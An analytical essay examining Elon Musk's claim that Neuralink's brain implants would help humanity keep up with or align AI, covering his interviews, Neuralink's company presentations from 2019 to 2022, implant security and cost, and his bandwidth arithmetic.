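Urban objected that computers would still think vastly faster than people with implants. Musk accepted the objection, but called his approach "directionally correct" and said that more bandwidth "would make it better".

He had been more confident the year before. In a 2016 interview with Y Combinator, quoted in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, he said that if anyone who wanted such an interface could have one, "then we solve the control problem as well", because "we are the AI collectively".

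Musk's answer to Urban gives up much of this argument. He had said that an AI would go its own way if people were too slow to talk to. If people will still be vastly slower after the merger, he can't be sure that the AI will stay with them. He can still make the more modest claim that each increase in bandwidth makes people somewhat safer.

That might be true of an implant that only reads from the brain, since people could express their wishes more fully and supervise AI more quickly. It is much less clear for an implant that also writes to the brain. If the AI is misaligned, more bandwidth gives it more influence over its user, and this danger could easily grow faster than the benefit. Increasing bandwidth is the right direction only if the AI is already trustworthy.

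Musk also asked why anyone would go in any other direction, and Russell's book is largely an answer. He proposes building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. He thinks that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line".

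Implants could still help with a plan like Russell's. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* distinguishes merging with AI, which it describes as unpopular among AI safety researchers, from using brain recordings to improve alignment techniques. A machine that learns what people want from their behaviour might learn it better if it also had some data on their brain activity. The implant would only need to read that activity, and the AI could remain a separate system that people were trying to make safe.

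Time and money spent on implants could instead go to other safety work. niplav thinks implants are probably less valuable than interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside AI systems, though writing the post raised niplav's estimate of implants' value by about half. AE Studio, a software consultancy, had put its profits into technologies such as BCIs in the hope of increasing human agency, and later set up a team to work on alignment directly.

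Hyperdimensional defends merging much as Musk does. The essay calls augmenting the brain probably the only way to keep up with AI, though it admits that "we have no idea" whether it will be enough, and warns that humans may lose their primacy if they don't try. That is a fair reason to build implants if the worry is being left behind, but it gives little reason to expect protection from an AI with bad goals, since connecting such an AI to your brain to keep up with it could be the quickest way to lose to it.

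## The 2018 interviews: spreading AI power among many people

Musk told Tim Urban in 2017 that once AI had far surpassed people, it might go rogue, or a small group might "monopolize AI power". Merging people with AI was mainly his answer to rogue AI. In two interviews in late 2018, he presented it as an answer to monopoly too. He argued that if billions of people had an AI layer, governments and large companies couldn't keep the power of AI to themselves.

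That February he had left the board of OpenAI, which he had co-founded partly to spread AI widely. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, reported the official reason, a potential conflict with Tesla's work on AI. OpenAI said Musk would continue to donate and advise. OpenAI later wrote, when it was his opponent in court, that in the autumn of 2017 he had demanded majority ownership, "absolute control" and the job of chief executive at its planned for-profit company. It said it refused because giving him unilateral control would be contrary to its mission. If OpenAI's account is right, Musk objected much less to concentrated power when he expected to hold it, though this doesn't refute the case for spreading power.

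### "If you can't beat it, join it"

On 7 September 2018 Musk talked at length about AI on the comedian Joe Rogan's podcast. According to the transcript on The Singju Post, he said AI worried him less than it used to, mostly because he had become more fatalistic. He said he had warned Obama, Congress and a meeting of all 50 state governors, and "nobody listened". He argued that regulators usually act only after years of deaths and investigations, which would be too late with AI. As an example of such delay, he said carmakers had fought seat belts for more than a decade.

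Musk thought merging with AI was "probably the best" outcome for people, saying, "If you can't beat it, join it." He said anyone who wanted superhuman cognition could have it, and if billions of people did, the future would be "the sum of human will". But a few minutes earlier, he had said of advanced AI that "we will not control it". He probably meant AI that stayed separate from people, in which case nearly all his hope depended on the merger.

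He made the case again in November on *Axios on HBO*, a television series by the news site Axios. Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* quotes him comparing people to other primates. When humans became much smarter than other primates, he said, they pushed those primates into "a very small habitat". The remaining ones live in zoos, or in jungles so confined that they are "sort of like big cages", and Musk thought people might end up the same way. He said Neuralink's long-term aspiration was symbiosis with AI, which would bring a "democratization of intelligence", so that intelligence was not "monopolistically held in a purely digital form by governments and large corporations". He thought this was "probably on the order of a decade" away, or about 2028.

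The primates illustrate well how a more intelligent species can ruin others without hating them, but they are a poor argument for democratization. Gorillas would have been no better off if every human had been equally clever, since they didn't lose their forests to a few humans who had monopolised intelligence.

That same month, as his email to Gabe Newell shows, Musk was planning to counter Google through Tesla, which is itself a large corporation.

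### Everyone from Krypton

The argument comes from Urban's essay on Wait But Why, which organises it around Lincoln's phrase "of the people, by the people, for the people". OpenAI was supposed to ensure that AI was made by and for the people. Neuralink would make it "of" the people by turning it into an extension of each person. Musk told Urban that a wise philosopher king would be fine, but that most dictators "tend to be quite horrible". He made the same point with Superman, saying it would be great if everyone came from Krypton, but a problem if there were only one Superman and he had "the personality of Hitler".

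Part of the reasoning is Greg Brockman's earlier argument at OpenAI that many AIs of similar power can keep any one bad actor in check. Urban calls this "checks and balances" and adds that people are less likely to lose control of AI when it is widely distributed and "varied in its goals".

Musk also thought that AI linked to the will of many people would produce a future many people wanted, "because it would be a function of their will". But giving each person what they want doesn't always produce what they want as a group. Earlier in the Rogan interview, Musk complained about the traffic in Los Angeles. Almost every driver wants to get home quickly, but if each had an AI layer that was brilliant at getting one person home, the roads might be no clearer. People would still need ways to settle conflicts and make agreements, such as elections, courts or markets. An implant might help them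 negotiate, but Musk didn't say how billions of people merged with AI would make decisions together.

### Who could afford one

"This is not a matter of earning power," Musk told Rogan, because people would earn vastly more after getting the implant. That is a reasonable argument for a loan, and students borrow for medical school on the same basis. But the higher pay might not last once millions of other people had the same advantage, which would make the loan harder to repay. Access would also depend on having enough people to perform the operations.

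In August 2020 Musk said the implant would be "quite expensive" at first but that the price would drop rapidly, according to The Independent's *Neuralink event as it happened*. He hoped to reduce it to a few thousand dollars. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing Bloomberg's account of documents for investors, that Neuralink expected approval for its first device by 2029. It planned 2,000 operations a year at first, for $100 million in revenue, and 20,000 a year by 2031, for at least $1 billion. Both projections work out to about $50,000 an operation, and Medical Device Network confirms that the documents assume this reimbursement. This price is for treating patients, and it could fall considerably before healthy people start buying the implant.

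The number of operations is a harder problem, because each person would need more than one. BloombergQuint's *Elon Musk Unveils Brain Computer Implanted in Pigs* reports that Musk expected people to have their devices removed and upgraded, just as nobody would want version one of a phone when everyone else had version three or four. If users replace their implants every ten years, 20,000 operations a year can keep only 200,000 people up to date. A billion users would need 100 million operations a year.

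Urban answered the worry about cost by comparing implants to mobile phones. He expected early adopters to be "pretty rich", as the first phone owners were. A 1983 mobile phone cost almost $9,000 in 2017 dollars, but by 2017 more than half of all people owned a mobile phone. Implants might well spread in the same way if robots took over the surgery. But phones took more than thirty years to become that common, and during a similar period only a few people would have the AI layer. By Musk's own comparison, that is the dangerous situation, with a handful of Supermen among billions of ordinary people.

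The early adopters might also influence how long it lasted. In *Yes, we can! But should we?*, Fekete (2026) warns that wealth could buy mental capacities that then earn more wealth, and that enhanced people could gain influence over who gets access next. Fekete, who is chief science officer at a company that measures brain activity, generally favours enhancement. He adds that people who would rather stay as they are might feel unable to refuse once their competitors at work can buy better concentration or persuasiveness. That pressure would make enhancement for "anyone who wants" it, in Musk's words, less voluntary than it sounds.

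Fekete doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. Wider access could narrow the gaps between people, and in November 2025 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that addresses fair access. Governments could pay for implants, as many do for vaccines. But according to *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), high costs and technical complexity already restrict access, particularly in poorer places. Most of the data also comes from high-income regions, which biases the models built from it, so even a free implant might work less well for people elsewhere.

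### Who runs the AI at the other end

Urban describes the AI layer as a customised system in the cloud, so somebody has to own the computers it runs on. A company that ran the AI layers of a billion people would hold a great deal of their intelligence, though not in a "purely digital form".

Musk gave Rogan an example of this, though he did not draw the conclusion himself. He described Google and the people connected to it as "one giant cybernetic collective", in which users are like "leaves on a big tree", "collectively programming the AI" with their questions and answers. Billions of people already feed their wishes into this shared system, but Google still decides what to build with it and how to make money from it.

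An implant company would have more influence over its users than a search engine does. Fekete points out that engineers have to decide which brain signals to measure, how to weigh them and what counts as success, and that a company may prefer users who keep coming back over users who are satisfied and free to leave. Musk had noticed the same incentive in social media, and told Rogan that these systems succeed through "limbic resonance", meaning they appeal to people's basic drives.

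Ownership could also be concentrated in one person. SpaceX is acquiring xAI, which owns the chatbot Grok. In February, Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) said the deal makes Musk's companies look "increasingly like a single enterprise". If such an enterprise supplied both the implant and the AI, it would be the kind of large corporation Musk warned about.

Regulators could improve on this arrangement by requiring implants to work with any supplier's AI, and people who trusted no supplier could run a model on their own computers. This would give users real control and preserve the variety that Urban's checks and balances depend on. If everyone's AI layer ran on the same model, a flaw in it would affect both the person misusing AI and the people meant to stop them. But even with a choice of models, people wouldn't have equal power, because an AI system can do more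 with more computing. Someone who owned a data centre would have a far stronger AI layer than someone with a laptop, even if their implants were identical.

### Hacked implants and hacked votes

When Urban asked whether other people could read his thoughts, Musk said no, because "you would have to will it", as with speaking. His answer describes how the device should work when the user and manufacturer are honest, but it doesn't cover what a thief or a government with a court order could do.

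*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the main danger to a typical modern implant with a wireless connection is remote attack, since few people can physically get at a device inside someone's head. Researchers took over an insulin pump remotely in 2011. Others have shown that an attacker can fool the software that interprets brain signals by changing what the user sees or hears, without touching the implant. A 2020 survey reproduced in the paper found no encryption in any of seven earlier implant designs, including Neuralink's. In August 2020, Neuralink's head of chip design said that privacy and security were "top priorities", and the company may well have added encryption since.

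Urban had warned in the essay that a hacker might change someone's thoughts or vote without the victim ever knowing. He imagined a terrorist group recruiting millions of people this way. Schroder and colleagues similarly fear that if many people used a standard implant, one breach could affect millions at once, and an attacker might disable the people who run a country's essential services.

In Musk's plan to democratize AI, the people who merge with it are supposed to supply the will that guides it. Musk told Axios that AI could already produce "incredibly effective propaganda" by monitoring how people react online and improving its message within milliseconds. An implant would let it monitor their brains' reactions. Whoever controlled the propaganda could then change what people wanted, and so control an AI that faithfully followed their combined wishes.

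Schroder and colleagues recommend encryption, strong checks on who can modify the software, and a way to install updates without surgery. Regulators could require all of these measures, which would prevent many attacks. But Schroder and colleagues also recommend keeping network connections to a minimum. A medical implant that moves a cursor doesn't need the internet for most purposes, while an AI layer in the cloud needs a fast connection nearly all the time. Security engineers would therefore want to remove the connection that Musk considers essential.

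### How many Supermen are safe?

Suppose a billion people have powerful AI layers and one in a million of them tries to cause a catastrophe each year. That makes 1,000 attempts a year, and the others would have to stop more than 99.999 per cent of them to keep the average below one catastrophe a century. The numbers are invented, but they show how good the defence has to be when so many people have the means to attack.

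The Superman comparison hides this difficulty because Superman is bulletproof. A planet full of Kryptonians might be fairly safe, since each could survive an attack by any other. People merged with AI would still have ordinary bodies. Their AIs' ability to protect them would depend on the weapon, and some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. For example, one person can release a virus that takes vaccines, hospitals and the cooperation of almost everybody to contain.

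In the Axios interview, Musk himself gave an example of how widely available technology can be dangerous. He said that anyone could make "a swarm of assassin drones for very little money" by combining ordinary drones, small explosive charges and the face-recognition chip from a phone. The drones would search a building until they found their target. "No new technology is needed," he said. Many people already own such a chip because it comes in their phones, but owning one doesn't protect them from the drones. Musk had also told Rogan that the most likely danger was "humans using it against each other", a danger that grows as more people get powerful AI.

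Urban, too, called it "a serious concern" that bad people could use the discoveries that OpenAI then planned to publish. He compared advanced AI to a magic wand, and still preferred many wands to one because the owner of the first might be able to stop anyone else from making another. This is the strongest argument for Musk's position. A society can recover from many kinds of attack, but a dictator with unbeatable AI might rule permanently. The argument is less persuasive if one of those attacks could kill most of humanity, because society would not recover from that either.

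Fekete proposes regulating what powerful individuals do and leaving their abilities alone. Great powers of persuasion aren't manipulation, he argues, "any more than physical strength is assault", though the authorities may step in when someone makes threats or prepares to cause harm. This works well for fraud or bullying, where a court can act afterwards. To prevent a catastrophe, the authorities would have to catch every serious preparation in time, which might require a great deal of surveillance if a billion people had AI layers. A government able to watch people that closely would hold much of the concentrated power Musk wanted to avoid.

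There are also options between giving powerful AI to one party and giving it to everyone. Several companies and governments could develop it under laws that made them answerable to the public, while everyone else used versions that refused to help with weapons. This would concentrate power more than Musk wanted, but far fewer people would have dangerous abilities than if everyone had powerful AI.

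### Whether phones would do

Musk told Rogan that a phone already makes its owner "vastly smarter". If so, the simplest way to democratize intelligence is to let everyone use good AI on the devices they own, which requires no surgery. This was OpenAI's aim in 2015.

Musk again answered with the bandwidth argument, saying that a phone gives its owner only "a tiny straw" and that people need "a giant river". But bandwidth has little to do with monopoly. Governments and companies lose their monopoly when other people can use AI of similar power and nobody can take that access away. Someone typing to an AI they control is better protected against monopoly than someone with a very fast link to an AI that a company can change overnight.

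Fekete has a more interesting argument for going beyond phones. He argues that better access to another intelligence "does not, by itself, extend our own", and that people could become consumers of achievements they can neither produce nor fully appreciate. This would be a serious loss in a democracy, because citizens who can't follow an AI's reasoning have trouble judging what a government does with it. He concedes that a well-designed assistant can preserve people's skills by requiring them to think for themselves, but he thinks this aim is too modest as machines improve.

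Fekete's remedy would be to enlarge the brain's own capacity to learn and understand, perhaps eventually by adding neurons, though he admits that this is far beyond present technology. An implant that delivered answers from the cloud wouldn't enlarge that capacity, since it would only give the brain faster access to another intelligence.

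## The company presentations of 2019 to 2022: how much was said about AI risk

Musk spoke only for himself in the 2018 interviews, but at three Neuralink events between 2019 and 2022 he presented alongside the engineers and surgeons who were building the implant, so we can compare his reasons for the work with theirs. Neuralink held all three events mainly to recruit staff, so the speakers had good reason to emphasize whatever they thought would attract talented engineers.

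### July 2019: "go along for the ride"

On 16 July 2019, Musk opened the launch event at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco with a slide of the company's goals. Business Insider's *Elon Musk finally took the wraps off his new brain microchip company* lists three: treating brain disorders and injuries, creating a brain-machine interface, and building towards symbiosis with AI. Musk admitted that the last goal was "going to sound pretty weird", according to Inverse's *Neuralink*, and then argued for it in a few sentences. SiliconANGLE (2019) quotes him as saying that "even under a benign AI, we will be left behind", but that with a high-bandwidth interface people would "have the option to go along for the ride". He added that nobody would have to get an implant.

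Musk had raised the same worry in 2016, when he compared humans to house cats. It is easier to accept than his warnings about extinction because it doesn't require AI to turn against anyone. Many AI researchers at the time rejected Musk's darker predictions, as Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* noted, but they could have accepted this one.

Benign AI seems to leave little need for Neuralink's implant. If "benign" means that the AI would help people, it could presumably design a much better implant, or find another way to bring along anyone who wanted to come. If it means only that the AI is harmless and pursues its own projects, people might well be left behind, but it isn't clear why such an AI would bring them along. Neuralink's implant would matter most in an intermediate case, where AI was safe and useful but people still had to build their own connection to it.

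Going along for the ride also implies having no control over the direction. That is much less than Musk promised in 2018, when he described a future that would be the sum of human will.

According to Axios, he also said that evening that Neuralink would cure serious illnesses and eventually "secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI". Dezeen's *Elon Musk's Neuralink implant will "merge" humans with AI* reports that he spoke of creating a "well-aligned future". But even if an implant helped people keep up with benign AI, that would be no reason to think it would make AI benign.

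Musk's colleagues talked about the device. Max Hodak, Neuralink's president, mentioned earlier work on robotic arms for paralysed people and on Parkinson's disease. Philip Sabes, the senior scientist, said research on stimulating the brain was "rooted in over a century" of work, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). The team described a chip with 1,024 electrodes, a robot to insert them, and a phone app for training users. They planned a first trial in people with quadriplegia caused by injuries high in the spinal cord. Hodak wanted five participants, according to MIT Technology Review.

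Audience questions began about 2 hours 47 minutes into the livestream, according to eTeknix's *Elon Musk Finally Unveils His Plans for Neuralink*. Asked how Neuralink would make money, Musk said that curing brain diseases would easily pay for the work. He then joked that anyone who merged with AI could "repay the loan with superhuman intelligence".

### August 2020: the pigs

On 28 August 2020, Musk gave the main talk at Neuralink's presentation and didn't mention AI. A transcript, *Neuralink broadcast* (Musk, 2020), runs to about 2,000 words. He said the goal was to solve "important brain and spine problems with a seamlessly implanted device", and that almost everyone who lives long enough will develop a neurological disorder. He then showed three pigs: one that had never had an implant, one whose implant had been removed, and one whose implant beeped when neurons connected to her snout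 fired.

Musk wanted to improve on existing brain stimulators by a factor of 100, then 1,000, then 10,000. In 2017 he had said improvements on that scale were needed to keep up with AI, but here he presented them as a way to treat conditions ranging from blindness and paralysis to insomnia and addiction.

AI came up only after the team joined Musk to answer questions. The moderator asked each of them for the "number one thing" on their wish list for the device. *The Neural Link* (Aviv, 2022) gives an edited transcript with answers from thirteen of Musk's colleagues, none of whom mentions AI. Dongjin Seo, a co-founder, wanted telepathy. Others hoped to restore sight, show people the pictures in their heads, learn how the brain works or keep a store of memories. Matthew MacDougall, the head neurosurgeon, wanted to reduce suffering. One engineer hoped that people and devices would end up "completely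 merging", but he meant stimulation so precise that the brain couldn't tell it came from outside.

Musk then said that on "a species-level basis" people would have to work out how to coexist with advanced AI. He returned to the tertiary layer of the 2017 essay and the "combined will of the people of Earth", and said a good symbiosis was important "from an existential threat standpoint". He said it might be "the most important thing that a device like this achieves". All this took about 145 words. In Aviv's version, Hodak speaks next and suggests testing the implant by whether a quadriplegic can play the video game *StarCraft* with it.

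Aviv moved two passages into the final round from elsewhere in the event, so the remark may have come earlier. Even so, Musk had given an entire talk about his company without mentioning what he considered perhaps its most important purpose.

Musk also used his usual bandwidth argument without applying it to AI. When Seo chose telepathy, Musk agreed that speech was "very slow" and that people spend much of their mental effort putting thoughts into words. A faster link would let them send each other the thoughts themselves. Seo could therefore want the same device as Musk, for nearly the same reason, without fearing AI.

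### November 2022: "My main motivation"

Musk returned to AI at the start of the "show and tell" on 30 November 2022. Gizmodo reported that he warned the audience he was going to be "a little bit repetitive". After describing the whole-brain interface as Neuralink's overarching goal, he asked how people could reduce the risk from a digital superintelligence "at a species level". *Beyond The Hype* has the fullest quotation. It is a hostile article by Broze, who campaigns against transhumanism, the movement to enhance people with technology. It quotes Musk as saying, "My main motivation: what do we do about AI?"

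Musk again hoped that AI would be benevolent and that people could go along for the ride, but he now said that bandwidth was the biggest limitation on both this and "aligning AI". Engadget's *Neuralink CEO Elon Musk expects human trials within six months* quotes him as calling bandwidth the "fundamental limitation" to address in order to reduce the long-term risk. *What I saw in the Neuralink Show and Tell Video* (Palmer, 2022) gives Musk's long-term goal for the company as "Alignment with artificial general intelligence".

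That is a stronger claim than the one he made in 2019. An interface that lets people go along with a benign AI depends on someone else to make the AI benign, whereas an interface for alignment would help do that. Musk justified both claims by saying that thumbs and voices are slow, but a faster link doesn't change the goals an AI has learned in training.

The event lasted about two and a half hours, and the engineers used most of it to explain how to charge an implant through the skin, how a robot inserts 64 threads in about 15 minutes, and how to get a fine needle through the tough membrane around the brain. They also showed monkeys responding to flashes of light produced by stimulating their visual cortex. The company was also working on spinal cord implants, and Fortune (2022) reported that Musk was confident of restoring "full-body functionality". Seo said the first product was for people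 with paralysis.

An abridged transcript on VoiceTube, a site for English learners, leaves out Musk's passage on AI, and what the engineers say afterwards is just as easy to follow without it.

| Event | When Musk raised AI | What he said about it | How much of the event | What his colleagues discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2019 | In his opening, and in a joke about the business | People will be "left behind" even by benign AI | A few sentences and one of three goals | The chip, the robot, surgery and a first trial |
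| 28 August 2020 | Only after the questions began | A good symbiosis matters because of an "existential threat" | About 145 words in an hour | Sight, telepathy, pain, memory and brain research |
| 30 November 2022 | In his opening | AI is his "main motivation", and bandwidth limits alignment | Part of the first few minutes of two and a half hours | Charging, the robot, upgrades, sight and paralysis |

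Musk's concern with AI nearly disappeared in 2020 and then came back in stronger terms. All the remarks about AI risk that reporters quoted from these events are his. Gulf News' *Elon Musk unveils brain computer implanted in pigs* (2020) was about right to describe keeping pace with AI as the end goal "at least for Musk".

### What the company put in writing

After the 2019 launch, Neuralink circulated a technical paper, *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels*. It describes flexible threads carrying up to 3,072 electrodes, a robot that can insert six threads a minute, and recordings from rats. Neither the abstract nor the closing discussion mentions AI risk. The abstract presents brain interfaces as a way to restore movement and sensation and to treat neurological disorders. The discussion raises the prospect of a patient with a spinal cord injury using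 a mouse and keyboard, and perhaps one day moving again.

Musk was the paper's only named author, which annoyed the researchers, according to Kahn and Vanian. The paper gives the implant a purely medical purpose, although Musk had just told an audience that it was needed to secure civilisation.

Engineers reading about electrodes wanted to know how many worked and for how long, so the omission of AI risk is weak evidence of anyone's motives. A paper about a battery needn't discuss climate change either, even if its author went into electric cars because of climate change.

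The company's descriptions of itself are more informative, because readers would expect them to state its purpose. Shortly before the launch, Neuralink said it was developing interfaces "to connect humans and computers", according to an earlier Inverse article. By the end of 2022 its mission statement was to "Create a generalized I/O platform for the brain", according to *Neuralink—Brain-Computer Interface*, a discussion on the Scanalyst forum. Neither description mentions AI or illness. Both could apply to a device for a patient, a gamer or someone afraid of superintelligence.

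Neuralink's recruiting was similarly practical. In July 2019 its website advertised eight engineering jobs and one in talent acquisition. It was hiring in fields including robotics, materials, chip design and optics. In 2020 Musk appealed to people who had "shipped a smartwatch or a phone", and told them they needed no experience with brains. In January 2022 the company advertised for a clinical trial director. As with the founding team, none of these jobs obviously called for expertise in AI safety. There were no trial notices to compare with the job advertisements, because the FDA hadn't yet let Neuralink test its implant in people.

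The AI goal did appear in company material, on the slide Musk showed in 2019. But someone who read only the technical paper, the mission statement and the job advertisements would have had little idea that Musk was worried about AI.

### Regulators and patients

Medical regulation partly explains this. Regalado had pointed out in 2017 that regulators would be reluctant to allow brain implants in healthy people, and Kenneth Shepard, a brain-interface researcher at Columbia University, made much the same point to Axios after the launch. Even a medical device would face a long wait. KQED reported that Ryan Stellar, of a start-up that helps companies deal with regulators, expected a trial of 100 to 1,000 people and at least two years of observation.

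Regulation explains why an application or a trial notice would be medical, but it doesn't explain when Musk chose to talk about AI. In July 2020 the FDA gave Neuralink a "breakthrough device" designation, which speeds up the review of promising treatments, and Musk told the audience at his talk that year that the company was working closely with the agency. He left AI out of the talk but raised it later in the same broadcast, where any regulator could hear it. In November 2022 he had even more reason to be careful, since Neuralink had submitted most of its paperwork and hoped to operate on its first patient in about six months, but he talked about AI in his opening remarks. Regulation also doesn't explain the mission statement, which a company trying to please the FDA would surely have written around patients.

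Neuralink might also have been discreet about AI risk to avoid putting off patients. After the 2022 event James Cavuoto, the editor of a trade newsletter, wrote in Neurotech Reports' *BCI Madness* (2022) that people with disabilities might avoid a company that saw them as "a stepping stone" to its founder's real goal, which he described as warding off "Hal", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also said rival companies had done more to get to know disabled people. His worry was reasonable, but Neuralink has since built up a long waiting list. Most people who can't move their hands probably care more about what the implant does than about why Musk paid for it.

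Musk gave different reasons to different audiences, but he also cited patients' needs when talking to his own staff. Felix Deku, who made tiny components for the implant, told Kahn and Vanian that Musk would sometimes say, "Guys, we need to do this, people need this device." Another former employee said that emails from despairing patients often prompted these remarks. The medical reason may have been sincere, since someone can both want to cure paralysis and fear superintelligence.

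### Ridicule and recruitment

The AI argument attracted mockery, with Kahn and Vanian calling the idea of merging with machines "bonkers". A July 2022 Fortune assessment of Musk's claims described restoring movement as "well within reach" but questioned whether an implant would protect people from AI. It treated superintelligence as science fiction, a view that seemed more plausible then than it does now. A company that wanted scientists to take it seriously had an obvious reason to emphasize restoring movement.

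Fear of ridicule would explain the documents better than it explains Musk's own statements. He called researchers who dismissed his fears "fools", and he repeated the argument in 2020 and 2022, although his remark about sounding weird shows that he knew how it came across. If ridicule had any effect, it probably influenced what his colleagues were willing to repeat.

Deepwater, an investment firm that follows neurotechnology, suspected that recruitment was the main reason for the change in tone after the 2017 essay. Deepwater's *Neuralink Event* argued that many scientists were probably sceptical of the grander vision, so a company that wanted to hire good people had to "start on planet earth". The firm noticed that the speakers in 2019 carefully separated current work from anything "aspirational", and thought someone had coached them. It also guessed that Neuralink held the event because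 it was having trouble hiring. Deepwater was guessing from outside the company, but its theory would explain why the launch consisted mostly of technical detail. The theory doesn't explain why Musk then brought up AI at every recruiting event.

Musk may have thought that talking about AI risk would attract some recruits. A few engineers who would never have changed jobs to build a better electrode might well join a company to protect humanity from AI. But there is little sign of such engineers in the presentations. Hodak said in 2019 that he had doubted Musk's ideas could work, and that Musk's refusal to accept that things were impossible had won him over. Seo said in 2022 that *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity, had drawn him to the field, but the scene that impressed him was the one in which the hero learns kung fu by downloading it.

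When the moderator at the 2020 presentation asked what people hoped for, Musk talked about AI, while thirteen colleagues named other things. Their answers are the best evidence that they didn't share his motive, or at least didn't put it first. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the question was about hopes rather than fears, each person had only a short turn, and some may have left AI to Musk because everyone knew he would raise it.

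If the staff had different motives from Musk's, it is unsurprising that the documents they helped to write left his out. The difference also affected the work. In 2022 the engineers listed their priorities as the safety of the implant, the ability to produce it at scale, and access to more regions of the brain. They hoped to increase the number of channels from about 1,000 to 16,000. All of these would help a paralysed patient, and Musk's AI layer would need them too. But that layer would also have to act on its user's wishes, and nobody on the engineering team presented any work on that.

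## The 2024 Fridman interview: is slow communication the real obstacle?

In 2022 Musk called bandwidth the "fundamental limitation" to address if people wanted to reduce the risk from AI. He gave his fullest explanation of why on 2 August 2024, on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman also interviewed three of Neuralink's staff and Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive its implant. A second patient had recently received one, and Musk was confident.

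### "Like talking to a tree"

Musk began by estimating how fast people communicate, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. A day has 86,400 seconds, and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes as single units) in a day, so he concluded that a person's average output must be "less than one bit per second". An AI, he said, might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. Even in the "most benign scenario", Musk said, the AI would get bored waiting for a person to "spit out a few words", and to the AI it would be "like talking to a tree".

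Musk came back to the tree comparison when Fridman asked about AI safety. Someone might look at a plant and want to make it happy, he said, "but it's not saying a lot". In this version, the AI is willing to help but doesn't know what people want. He thought a much higher human output rate would "better align collective human will with AI", and that implants could raise the rate by three, six or perhaps more orders of magnitude (at least a thousandfold).

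Musk had been making this argument since 2016, when he described people as "I/O bound" at the Code Conference. Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes him telling Y Combinator the same year that "we're currently bandwidth limited". In Tim Urban's 2017 essay he added a theory of language, which he repeated to Fridman in more detail.

Musk compares speech to lossy compression, in which software shrinks a file, such as a photograph, by permanently discarding some detail. A speaker guesses what the listener already knows and compresses a concept into a few syllables, and the listener tries to reconstruct the concept from them. Musk told Urban that two people with implants could send each other the uncompressed concept directly.

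With Fridman he was more doubtful about skipping compression. He said it might be "a helpful thing to do", because people who can say only a few things have to work out which ones matter. If the data rate went up, he expected communication to become "far more verbose". His first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory and he thought about every byte, whereas a phone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes. He still preferred the bigger computer, but if much of the extra output is padding, an AI receiving a thousand times as much data would learn far less than a thousand times as much about what people want.

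### Checking the daily average

Musk counts each token as one bit in his arithmetic. Someone who communicated 86,400 tokens in a day would average one token per second, but a token usually carries several bits.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a better conversion. Readers can often guess the next letter in English text, so each letter carries only about 1 bit. A five-letter word carries about 5 bits, so a person would have to produce 86,400 / 5 = 17,280 words a day to average one bit per second over the day's 86,400 seconds.

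Someone who speaks 16,000 words and writes another 2,000 in a day averages 18,000 × 5 / 86,400 = 1.04 bits per second. Someone who says and writes half as much averages 0.52. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter for the information in English. The top of that range would raise the first person's average to 1.56. Musk's figure is about right, though a talkative person could exceed it.

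The daily average doesn't support Musk's conclusion, because it mostly reflects how much people choose to say, and a faster link wouldn't give them more to say. At 160 words a minute, a comfortable pace for a lecture, 16,000 words take 100 minutes, which leaves about fourteen waking hours without talking. People are sometimes silent because no one is there to listen, but those who can talk to an AI system on their phone don't do so all day either. If slow speech were keeping people from expressing their thoughts, they would surely talk for more than a tenth of their waking hours.

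### Typing, talking and moving a cursor

The rates are higher while people are communicating. Zheng and Meister take 120 words a minute as the speed of an advanced typist, which is 10 keystrokes, or 10 bits, per second. A lecturer speaking at 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister also cite a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, which found that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second. Speakers produce around six syllables a second, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, so each syllable would carry about 6.5 bits. Languages spoken faster tend to carry less information per syllable, which keeps the total roughly constant. Zheng and Meister point out that the 39-bit figure includes much of the redundancy of language, so the true rate is lower. That probably explains most of the gap between 39 and 13 bits per second.

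Neuralink measures its implants with a game called Webgrid, in which the computer highlights one square on a grid and the player clicks on it. Bliss Chapman, who worked on the software that decodes the brain signals, explained the scoring to Fridman. If the grid has N squares, the score in bits per second is

log₂ N × (correct clicks − incorrect clicks) / seconds played.

(Some versions use N − 1, to allow for a delete key.) A 35-by-35 grid has 1,225 squares, so each correct click is worth log₂ 1,225 ≈ 10.3 bits. A player who makes 62 correct clicks and 2 wrong ones in a minute scores 10.3 bits per second.

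Chapman put the record before Neuralink at 4.2 to 4.6 bits per second. Neuralink (2024) reports that Arbaugh reached 4.6 in his first research session and later 8.0, while its own engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. He later reached 9.51 with only 15 per cent of his electrodes active, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* lists a highest score of 10.39, by Nick Wray, who has ALS, and Neuralink's *Play Webgrid* confirms that trial participants have passed 10. Some people who can't use their hands can now control a cursor about as well as Neuralink's engineers can with a mouse.

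But Webgrid measures cursor control. The computer chooses the square, so a correct click carries no message about what the player wants. Chapman said Arbaugh sometimes played from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. Four hours at 8 bits per second comes to 115,200 bits, or an average of 1.33 bits per second over the day. By Musk's measure, Arbaugh would have communicated more in those four hours than most people do in a day, without expressing a preference. If he used the same skill to type one letter a second on a screen, he would write 12 words a minute, which is 1 bit per second of English.

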